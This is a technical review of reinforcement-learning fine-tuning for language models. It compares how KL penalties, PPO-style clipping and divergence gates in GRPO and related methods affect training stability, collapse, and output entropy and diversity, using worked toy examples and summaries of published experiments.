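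When the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides only the task reward, and the balance point moves. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where GRPO comes to rest, leaving clipping aside. With large groups, a right-or-wrong reward and the K3 penalty, the condition for this example is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = \beta\left(1 - \frac{0.01}{q}\right).$$

| $\beta$ | Intended optimum | GRPO's resting point |
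|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

A coefficient large enough to keep token 3 rare under the intended objective still allows its probability to reach 80% under GRPO. Doubling the reward would also double its standard deviation, so the right-hand column would not change. Vojnovic and Yun note that a widely used library, TRL, had a default $\beta$ of 0.04, and they expect the reward to dominate at such values. With that $\beta$, token 3's probability under GRPO settles at 0.998 in this example.

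Replacing K3 with the correct KL gradient brings a different complication. The balance condition becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{99}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right),$$

and at $\beta = 0.5$ it holds at $q \approx 0.38$ and again at about 0.91. The lower point is stable. The upper one is a watershed, above which the standard deviation shrinks so fast that the magnified reward outruns the penalty and $q$ heads for 1. Vojnovic and Yun also give an example in which this combination has more than one resting point.

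Clipping can then decide where the run ends. According to *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), unclipped GRPO with large groups moves to the reference probability times the exponential of the standardised reward over $\beta$, if the optimiser runs to convergence on each batch. On the first batch, token 3's standardised reward is 10.05 above the others', so its odds grow by a factor of $e^{20.1}$ and $q$ jumps past the watershed to almost exactly 1. If clipping keeps each increase small, $q$ climbs from 0.01 and stops at 0.38. A real network would rarely move so far on one batch, but the example shows that limiting the size of updates can change where a run ends when there is more than one possible endpoint.

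### A mean-field analysis

The example suggests that clipping should stop mattering when steps are small and that the KL penalty should still change the outcome. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach both conclusions in a more general model. They sort a prompt's possible responses into a few recurring lines of reasoning, some correct and some not, and follow the total probability $p$ of the incorrect ones. Their mean-field equation describes the average course of GRPO training and leaves out sampling noise:

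$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\big(\|y\|^2 + \|z\|^2\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $J$ measures the checker's quality as the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of incorrect responses it accepts. The vectors $y$ and $z$ describe how probability is split within the correct and incorrect groups, and the last factor is larger when each group's probability is concentrated on one response.

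Clipping appears only in the $O(\eta^2)$ remainder. One update moves a ratio by an amount proportional to $\eta$, which is too small to reach the clipping limit when $\eta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes fresh responses for every update, so it nearly assumes its conclusion.

The three-token example has one correct response, two incorrect ones and a perfect checker ($J = 1$). With $\eta = 0.1$, the equation gives a 1.8% increase in token 3's probability in the first update. If every update uses a fresh batch, clipping never takes effect, and $q$ takes roughly 115 updates to reach 0.5. If the optimiser makes 16 updates per batch, token 3 reaches the clipping limit after about ten, even though each step is small. Clipping can therefore be ignored only when the policy changes little over all the updates on a batch.

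The model also predicts the change in token 2's probability. Rad and colleagues show that probability within the incorrect group spreads towards an even split. In the example, token 1 starts ten times as likely as token 2. By the time $q$ reaches 0.5, token 1 is only about twice as likely, and token 2 has risen to about 0.20 before starting to fall. The KL-penalised optimum keeps the ratio at ten to one.

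For the KL penalty, Rad and colleagues add a restoring term,

$$-\beta\,p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{(1-p)\,p_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of an incorrect response. Without this term, $p$ goes to 0 if $J$ is positive and to 1 if $J$ is negative. With it, for a fixed split within each group, $p$ settles at a single point strictly between the two, as token 3 did.

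The location of that point is less reliable than its existence. The restoring term isn't multiplied by $\eta$, so the balance depends on the learning rate. With $\beta = 0.2$ and the initial split between tokens 1 and 2, the balance point is $q = 0.50$ for $\eta = 1$ and $q = 0.011$ for $\eta = 0.1$. In ordinary training the learning rate multiplies both gradients and cancels. The equation also combines a plain gradient for the reward with a natural gradient for the penalty. A natural gradient rescales each step to the geometry of probabilities. This mix leaves an extra factor of $p(1-p)$ on the reward side, which keeps the reward term bounded near $q = 1$. That is why Rad and colleagues find one resting point, while the calculation in the previous subsection gave a watershed.

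The difference between the KL penalty and clipping matters most when the checker is misleading. Suppose it accepts wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, with $J = -0.1$. In the three-token example, the ordinary KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.2$ lets the probability of token 3 fall from 0.010 to 0.006 and no further. With clipping alone, it can fall by a fifth per batch, reaching 0.00007 after 22 batches and continuing towards zero.

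Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the checker. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. It solved 20.8% after training with a perfect checker, 13.4% after training at $J = 0$, and 0.16% after training at $J = -0.1$. They set $\beta$ to zero in all these runs, so the runs do not test the prediction about the KL penalty.

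### The devices side by side

| | KL penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The reference model, usually fixed for the run | The rollout policy, replaced with every batch |
| Timing | No effect at the first update of the run, then grows with drift. In the reward, it changes only when a new batch arrives | No effect at the first update on any batch. Acts once a token's ratio has left the range in the direction of its advantage |
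| Effect on magnitude | Adds a graded correction that can shrink, cancel or reverse a token's update | Keeps the token's surrogate term or removes it entirely |
| Attribution | Gives credit or blame for drift from the reference, even where the reward gives none | Gives no new credit or blame, but withholds it from some tokens, most often rare ones |
| Long-run optimum | Moves it. With the intended penalty, $q$ settles at 0.07, 0.60 or 0.995 for $\beta$ = 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 | Leaves it at $q = 1$ and limits the speed of approach, imperfectly |

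## Experiments on training stability and speed

Controlled experiments can test whether a training run needs clipping or a KL penalty to stay stable. They compare runs that are identical except for one of these devices. In a stable run, the reward rises and then levels off, while in a collapse it falls, sometimes to zero.

### Early tests on simulated robots and human preferences

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties in the 2017 PPO paper. They trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with one million timesteps and three random seeds per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The KL penalties in this test penalized divergence from the rollout policy.

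| Version | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Restraining the policy updates mattered far more than the choice of method. Without any restraint, the policy for HalfCheetah, a running-robot task, ended up much worse than a random one, which pulled the average score below zero. The best clipping setting beat the best penalty by 0.08, but raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the clipping score by 0.12. These networks also had more opportunity to drift than a language model usually does, because Schulman and colleagues made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates per batch. Language-model runs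 typically make fewer than 20.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined how much of PPO's success came from clipping in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO's standard code also rescaled rewards, reduced the learning rate over time and initialised the network in a particular way, while TRPO's code did none of this. When they ran both algorithms with and without these details, the details explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO with the details but without clipping did about as well as the full version. The −0.39 in the table is therefore a result for one unclipped configuration, not for training without clipping in general.

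The first evidence from language models was similar. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models against reward models of human preference and found that PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that turning clipping off did no harm. Most later experiments use verifiable rewards and longer responses, and their results are less reassuring about turning clipping off.

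### Four ways to add the same KL penalty

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, on the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each model generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four. Training was fully on-policy, so clipping had no effect.

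| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, plus noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong, can push tokens further from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | That of the forward KL | Stable |

The results for K3 in the reward fit the theory well, but those for K1 in the loss fit it less well. Llama was unstable at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 but not at 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper describes its run at 0.1 as unstable in one place and stable in another. The noise is proportional to $\beta$, so it should do more harm as $\beta$ grows. The irregular pattern suggests that whether some of these runs were stable was due to chance.

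Both stable versions did better with a smaller $\beta$, and K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1's average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences. Because the larger advantage was on different subjects for the two models, these results don't show that a correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

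The same $\beta$ doesn't necessarily restrain the policy equally in each setup. K1 in the reward could therefore have scored higher because it held the policy back less, since a weaker penalty gave better scores throughout. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, though they say that this doesn't directly explain the difference in accuracy. They also ran K3 in both the loss and the reward, which restores the correct gradient. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, this version also beat K3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all on the science questions. K3 in the loss therefore does worse because of the gradient it produces there, not because of the K3 formula itself. It remains unclear whether the direction or the strength of that gradient is responsible.

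Because the penalties can restrain the policy by different amounts, Tang and Munos plotted training reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same MATH problems, with four responses per prompt. With K1 in the loss, the policy had to diverge the most to reach a given reward, as expected, since that penalty doesn't restrain it. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. They suggest this is because the policy stayed so close to the starting model that the forward and reverse KL were almost the same.

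That explanation doesn't fully reconcile their result with Shah and colleagues'. Tang and Munos show their comparison at $\beta = 0.001$, and Shah and colleagues' penalties were at least 50 times as strong, which should have kept the policy closer to the reference and made the two versions more alike. The choice of metric seems a better explanation. Training with either penalty can produce the same curve of reward against divergence but end at a different point on it for the same $\beta$. A strong penalty also makes up more of each update, so errors in its gradient matter more.

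The choice of estimator made a clear difference when the policy started far from its target. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them on the smaller model's own responses. The correct gradient for each token's own drift reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss made little progress. Including the drift of later tokens reduced the divergence faster, and subtracting a baseline or dropping the terms for earlier tokens made the reduction faster still. Reinforcement learning from a reference model rarely starts with such a large divergence, but a long run with a small $\beta$ could reach one.

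None of this shows that an on-policy run benefits from a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict a program's outputs from its inputs, or its inputs from its outputs, using $\beta = 0.1$ in the runs with a penalty. The run without a KL penalty scored highest.

### The KL penalty on old data

The penalty was more useful when the responses came from older versions of the model. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses may come from a version several updates behind. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a $\beta$ of only 0.005.

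Training without a KL penalty was unstable. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it, but using K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward didn't. The ranking was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10, and K1 in the reward again had the higher final accuracy.

So a penalty against a fixed reference model can have some of the effect that people usually attribute to clipping. It probably does this by slowing the policy's overall movement, which keeps the current policy closer to whichever older version generated the data. The effect is indirect because the penalty doesn't measure the distance to that older version.

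### Removing the gate and the ratio weight separately

In a 2026 study of the importance ratio, Zhang and colleagues removed the ratio weight and the gate in turn. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO, using 128 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt, two updates per batch and no KL penalty.

Over 300 steps, setting every weight to 1 while keeping the gate barely affected stability and slowed improvement only slightly. Removing the gate while keeping the weights made training unstable. In DAPO and GSPO, setting the weights to 1 while keeping the gate also did no harm.

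With two updates per batch, this was an easy test for training without the weight, because the weight could only matter at the second update, when most ratios were probably still close to 1. The gate could also close only at the second update, but removing it still destabilised the run. Zhang and colleagues expect the weight to matter more when each batch is used for many updates. With clipping, GRPO stayed stable at 8 and even 16 updates per batch, although its peak reward was 0.74 at 8 and 0.68 at 16.

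The exception was Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Version of Dr. GRPO | Final reward after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.74 |
| Without the ratio weight | 0.71 |
| Without the gate | 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates. If one response in a group of eight is correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the correct response's advantage is 0.875 before the division and 2.65 after it. If four are correct, the advantage goes from 0.5 to 1. The division makes every advantage at least twice as large. However, the Adam optimiser cancels most of an overall change in scale. It doesn't cancel the extra weight that the division gives to prompts where nearly every response is right or nearly every response is wrong. That extra weight may be the real source of the instability, but the experiment can't separate its effect from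 that of larger updates.

### Training with one update per batch

Zhang and colleagues' fully on-policy GRPO run, in which clipping could never take effect, improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, after the policy had moved far from the reference model. A similar run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems also deteriorated sharply late in training. These results suggest that on-policy data alone doesn't make training safe. Fresh responses keep the surrogate objective accurate at each update, but they don't limit the size of the update.

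Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ didn't prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Zhang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference model without blocking the particular updates that cause damage. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was tiny compared with GRPO's advantages, which are typically around 1 in size. If a token has become 100 times as likely as under the reference model, K1 in the reward would subtract about 0.005 from the token's advantage for its own drift, and K3 in the loss would subtract about 0.001.

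Results from a related objective, GPG, give some support to the simpler explanation. GPG has neither a ratio weight nor a gate, and when Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, both runs collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps. A sufficiently strong KL penalty in the loss stabilised it, but they don't report the coefficient. In the on-policy GRPO run they tried only a coefficient of 0.001, and they acknowledge that a stronger penalty might have delayed or prevented the collapse. These experiments therefore don't show how strong a KL penalty must be to replace the gate.

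### Which updates cause the damage

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), ignores the rollout policy. It discards a whole response if the current policy already finds it very likely, meaning that the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86. The motivation is a bound on how far the policy must move. Changing a token's probability from $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ costs a KL divergence of at least about

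$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change therefore costs about 25 times as much at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5.

With this gate, fully on-policy training on Countdown remained stable. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit doesn't come from training on less data. A version that discarded likely responses only when their advantage was positive also collapsed, so likely responses with negative advantages were enough to cause collapse. One possible reason is that a wrong answer contains many correct steps, and a negative advantage for the whole response lowers the probability of those steps too.

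Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different approach. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy on them. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each and was used for four updates. The context limit was 8,000 tokens. They used BF16, a 16-bit number format with coarse rounding, to make numerical issues easier to see.

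Policy-gradient training with the ratio weight but no gate collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are only around one millionth. During training, the gap between the probabilities computed by the generation program and the training program kept growing. Capping the weight at 3, as in CISPO, made training collapse sooner. DPPO, which gates updates based on the divergence between the two policies, kept the gap small and reached nearly perfect accuracy.

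To find the cause, Qi and colleagues went back to the unstable version and looked for the smallest mask that would stabilize it. They only had to block negative-advantage tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since the rollout. These tokens made up no more than 0.5% of updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

Qi and colleagues also found that the share of these updates rose as the reward became more erratic. That correlation is weak evidence, since a failing policy might produce more large drops. The mask is much better evidence, because it changed only those updates and the run did not collapse.

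The result doesn't particularly favour a divergence gate over PPO's clipping. A token whose probability falls by 0.5 has lost at least half of its rollout probability, so its ratio is 0.5 or lower. That is below PPO's lower limit of 0.8, so PPO would also block a further decrease, provided the ratio is measured against the rollout policy.

Qi and colleagues tested PPO's rule, DPPO and the minimal mask with rollout probabilities recomputed by the training program, and training collapsed with all three. A ratio based on recomputed probabilities starts at exactly 1, even when the generation program assigned the token a very different probability.

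Using the recorded probabilities also saves time, about 25% of training time according to Qi and colleagues. LGPO needs no rollout probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it took 2.85 hours for one pass over about 7,500 training examples, compared with 3.37 hours for GRPO with recomputation. With the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was nearly the same, at 26.0% for LGPO and 25.5% for GRPO. LGPO's time advantage would be smaller if GRPO used the recorded probabilities.

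### Faster learning from rare tokens

Clipping can also slow training, and Qi and colleagues tested how much its bias against rare tokens contributes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base using GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Removing both limits for tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1 made the reward rise substantially faster.

Next, they removed one limit at a time for the same tokens.

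| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Upper only | Little gain in speed |
| Lower only | Much faster at first, then a decline |
| Both | Fast and stable |

In Qi and colleagues' runs, most of the extra speed came from letting updates push unlikely tokens down further. This is somewhat surprising, since DAPO raised only the upper limit and kept the lower one to protect unlikely tokens. The later decline, which coincided with a loss of variety in the model's outputs, shows that there was reason to keep the lower limit, although freeing the upper limit as well was enough to avoid the decline.

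At step 50 of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the tokens that clipping blocked most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". Many of these are common overall but were unlikely in a particular context. Together, unlikely tokens can make up a noticeable share of those sampled. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* reports that 7.8% of sampled tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

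### Divergence gates in larger runs

Qi and colleagues then compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The models were Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. In most of the 30-billion-parameter runs, the model wrote 4,096 responses per batch, and each batch was used for eight updates. The three methods differed only in the gate, and all capped the ratio weight at 5. GRPO used limits of 0.8 and 1.27, DPPO mostly allowed a change of up to 0.2 in the sampled token's probability, and CISPO had no gate.

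DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five configurations. GRPO collapsed when it started from the version of the 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length, and CISPO failed completely on the base version. Rollout router replay makes the training program use the same subnetworks as the generation program, which removes one source of mismatch. DPPO without this technique still did better than GRPO and CISPO with it.

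Qi and colleagues capped the weight at 5 in their larger runs, although capping it at 3 in their smaller test had made collapse come sooner. The larger runs therefore show that a divergence gate works with a cap, but they don't test the very large weights that DPPO would otherwise give to rare tokens whose probability has risen sharply.

DPPO was also faster with a learned reward. In one run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it reached a reward-model score of 51.3 at step 150, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges pairs of responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO. DPPO's lead was much smaller on the benchmark than in reward, so part of its faster gain in reward came without a matching improvement in the responses.

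Part of DPPO's lead could come from differences in tuning, so Qi and colleagues varied the limits of both methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. DPPO performed about equally well with limits from 0.10 to 0.20, while GRPO's results varied more with its upper limit. Every DPPO setting they tried beat every GRPO setting. But they kept GRPO's lower limit at 0.8 throughout, and their results with rare tokens suggest that the lower limit affects training speed more than the upper one.

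### A smooth penalty in place of a gate

The June 2026 paper on divergence regularisation asks whether it is better to pull a token back than to stop updating it. Its method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), replaces the gate with a continuous weight,

$$w_t = 1 - \mathrm{sign}\big(A_t(\rho_t - 1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{roll}}(y_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta},$$

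which multiplies the ordinary $\rho_t A_t$. Take $\delta = 0.15$ and a token with a negative advantage and a rollout probability of 0.90. If its current probability is 0.80, the weight is 0.33, so the optimiser still lowers it but less strongly. At 0.70 the weight is −0.33, and the optimiser raises it again. When the advantage points back towards the rollout policy, the weight is above 1.

An older method, simple policy optimization (SPO), does the same with the ratio instead of the absolute change, which can give rare tokens extreme weights. For a token with a positive advantage whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, SPO with a limit of 0.2 gives a weight of −494, while DRPO gives 0.93.

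*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* compares DRPO and SPO with GRPO, DPPO and training without any gate or penalty. The six settings use models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and two of them use an 8-bit number format, either for generation alone or for both generation and training. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in every setting. GRPO and SPO often collapsed in the 8-bit runs. DPPO trained stably on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base but often learned more slowly than DRPO and finished with a lower score.

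One variant used DPPO's full-strength update inside the limit and DRPO's correction only beyond it. It did about as well as full DRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from pulling tokens back once they pass the limit. Standard KL and total variation penalties towards the rollout policy did worse than DRPO. This partly revisits the 2017 comparison of clipping with a KL penalty, and suggests that how a penalty weights individual tokens matters more than whether a gate or a penalty restrains the update.

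The paper gives 12.5 as DRPO's "regularization threshold", which is hard to reconcile with the formula. A probability can't change by more than 1, so $\delta = 12.5$ would keep the weight between 0.92 and 1.08, and the weight could never reverse an update. The number may refer to a differently scaled coefficient, and anyone reproducing the result would need to check the code. Xiangxin Zhou and Penghui Qi worked on both this paper and the one that introduced DPPO, so the evidence for gating or penalising absolute probability changes comes largely from overlapping groups of researchers.

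### Why some runs survive without a gate

The experiments gave conflicting results when nothing limited how far the policy moved from the rollout policy. None of the runs in the table had a KL penalty or a working gate.

| Study | Model and task | Advantage divided by standard deviation | Updates per batch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Yes | 2 | Unstable within 300 steps |
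| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | No | 2 | Stable for 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Yes | 1 | Collapsed within 800 steps |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, program inputs and outputs | No | 1 | Best of the versions tested |
| Qi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | No | 4 | Collapsed |
| *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* | Six settings | No | More than 1 | Accuracy dropped in three |

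Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for the difference between Zhang and colleagues' two runs with two updates per batch. It can't be the only factor in stability, because Qi and colleagues' run collapsed without it. In the last study, accuracy with Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 0.25 to 0.17, but in some other settings training without any restraint did better than training with GRPO's clipping.

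Run length is one plausible reason. Zhang and colleagues extended their on-policy runs to 800 steps because the collapse came late, but they ran Dr. GRPO without a gate for only 300. Shah and colleagues' main on-policy comparison ended after 250 steps, and a run that looks stable at that point might still fail later.

Numerical mismatch is another possible cause of failure. Qi and colleagues used long responses and coarse rounding, which expose the mismatch, and their runs without a gate failed as it grew. Countdown responses need only a few lines of arithmetic, so errors have less room to build up. But training on Countdown also collapsed with one update per batch, so mismatch isn't necessary for a failure. More updates per batch also give the policy more time to drift, but the same collapse shows that reusing data isn't necessary either.

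The conflicting results for a KL penalty may be due to differences in its strength. Zhang and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both trained on Countdown, where a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ failed to stabilise on-policy GRPO but one with $\beta = 0.005$ stabilised asynchronous Dr. GRPO. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step Dr. GRPO omits. With right-or-wrong rewards, this at least doubles the advantages but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. The successful penalty was therefore at least ten times as strong relative to the reward, if both penalties were in the loss.

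## Experiments on exploration and diversity of outputs

Stable training can still produce a model that answers each question nearly the same way every time. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model samples, so such a model generates little new to learn from. Clipping and the KL penalty both affect how fast outputs lose diversity. The experiments measure diversity in three ways, which sometimes give different results.

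Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token distribution is. For one context $s$, it is $H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)$, and papers usually report an average over many tokens. Strategy diversity is the number of distinct methods the model uses to solve a problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, and mean@k is the average accuracy of those k responses.

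Suppose a model chooses among four methods with equal probability at the first token of a 500-token response, and every later token is deterministic given the earlier ones. Its average entropy is 0.003 nats per token. Another model always uses the same method but chooses between two synonyms with equal probability at 100 of its 500 tokens. Its average entropy is 0.139 nats per token, fifty times as high.

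Models with the same average accuracy can have very different pass@k. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@32 of almost 100%, while one that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@32 of 30%.

### Why entropy falls

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss a formula by Cui and colleagues for the change in entropy after one small update. With step size $\eta$, it is

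$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y),\,A(y)\big).$$

Entropy falls when the more probable responses also have higher advantages. For example, a model might give one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If the likely answer is right, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.198 and entropy falls. If the unlikely answer is right, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises until that answer's probability passes 50%. Once a model gets most questions right, the first case is more common, so some loss of entropy is part of learning.

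A KL penalty replaces $A$ with $A - \beta\ell$, which adds $\eta\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi_\theta, \ell)$ to the change in entropy. This term is zero at the reference model and positive once training has sharpened the policy, so the penalty then raises entropy. If the reference model gave both answers in the example a probability of 0.5, the covariance is 0.434. The penalty would then cancel all of the reward's effect on entropy at $\beta = 0.46$, but only about 0.2% of it at $\beta = 0.001$.

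### Opposite effects of the two clipping limits

Clipping changes entropy by removing some tokens from the covariance. Xi and colleagues call this the Entropy-Clip Rule, and it gives four cases.

| Update | Effect on entropy | When clipping blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a likely token | Falls | Rarely, and never if its rollout probability is above 0.83 |
| Raise an unlikely token | Rises | At the upper limit, often after a small change |
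| Lower a likely token | Rises | At the lower limit, after it has lost a fifth of its probability |
| Lower an unlikely token | Falls | At the lower limit, often after a small change |

Most of the tokens that reach either limit are unlikely ones. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit mainly blocks updates that would have reduced it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects. Let $u = -\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s) - H$, which is positive for a token less likely than is typical in its context. For one of the two update rules they analyse, the change in entropy is proportional to

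$$\mathbb{E}[A\,u] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,u \mid \text{below}\big] \;-\; q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,u \mid \text{above}\big].$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a sampled token's ratio is below the lower limit, and $q$ is the probability that it is above the upper limit. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping.

The signs of the other two terms depend on $u$ being positive for the clipped tokens. Park and colleagues prove that $u$ is positive when one token dominates the context. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their proof requires that token to have a probability of nearly 99%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 63% of the contexts met a 99% threshold before training and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most contexts, but the support comes from experiments for the uncertain ones, where more than one token has a real chance of being sampled.

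Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping. If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is independent of the response, so the first term averages to zero and only the clipping terms remain. Park and colleagues used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Entropy fell with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. Symmetric limits also reduced entropy in small Llama and OLMo models. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ did not change the direction of these effects, as expected from such a weak penalty.

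A repeat of the test used a Qwen model with random weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probability. The model's entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats over the whole run. The bias thus depends on the uneven probabilities a model learns in pretraining.

The theory describes plain gradient steps, whereas real training uses an optimiser with momentum and parameters that all tokens share. Park and colleagues therefore made one ordinary update, copied the model and the optimiser's state four times, and made a second update with neither clipping limit, only the lower, only the upper, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015, which explains why a symmetric clipping range loses entropy overall.

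### Changing the limits in practice

DAPO's developers had already found that raising the upper clipping limit counteracts entropy collapse. Park and colleagues removed the upper and lower limits one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Limits in use | Mean@32 | Pass@32 |
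|---|---|---|
| Both, at 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 2.7 |
| Lower limit only | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 58.5% ± 2.6 |
| Upper limit only | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 50.2% ± 4.7 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), although its average accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the harder tests. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. These runs also stayed stable for over 200 steps. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the most damaging updates were large drops in probability for tokens with negative advantages, which only the lower limit blocks.

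In a separate search over 15 pairs of lower and upper limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose with entropy, while mean@32 showed no clear relation to it. Entropy grew out of control at every upper limit tested when the lower limit was 0.9, but not when it was 0.85.

Xi and colleagues found effects in the same directions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Raising the upper clipping limit improved accuracy and made entropy climb quickly instead of falling. Relaxing the lower limit reduced accuracy and made entropy collapse sooner. In their adaptive method, BAPO, they let the upper limit vary between 1.2 and 3.0 and the lower limit between 0.6 and 0.9, aiming for tokens with positive advantages to contribute 40% of the objective.

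| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning only | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| | GRPO | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| | BAPO | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning only | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| | GRPO | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| | BAPO | 87.1 | 80.0 |

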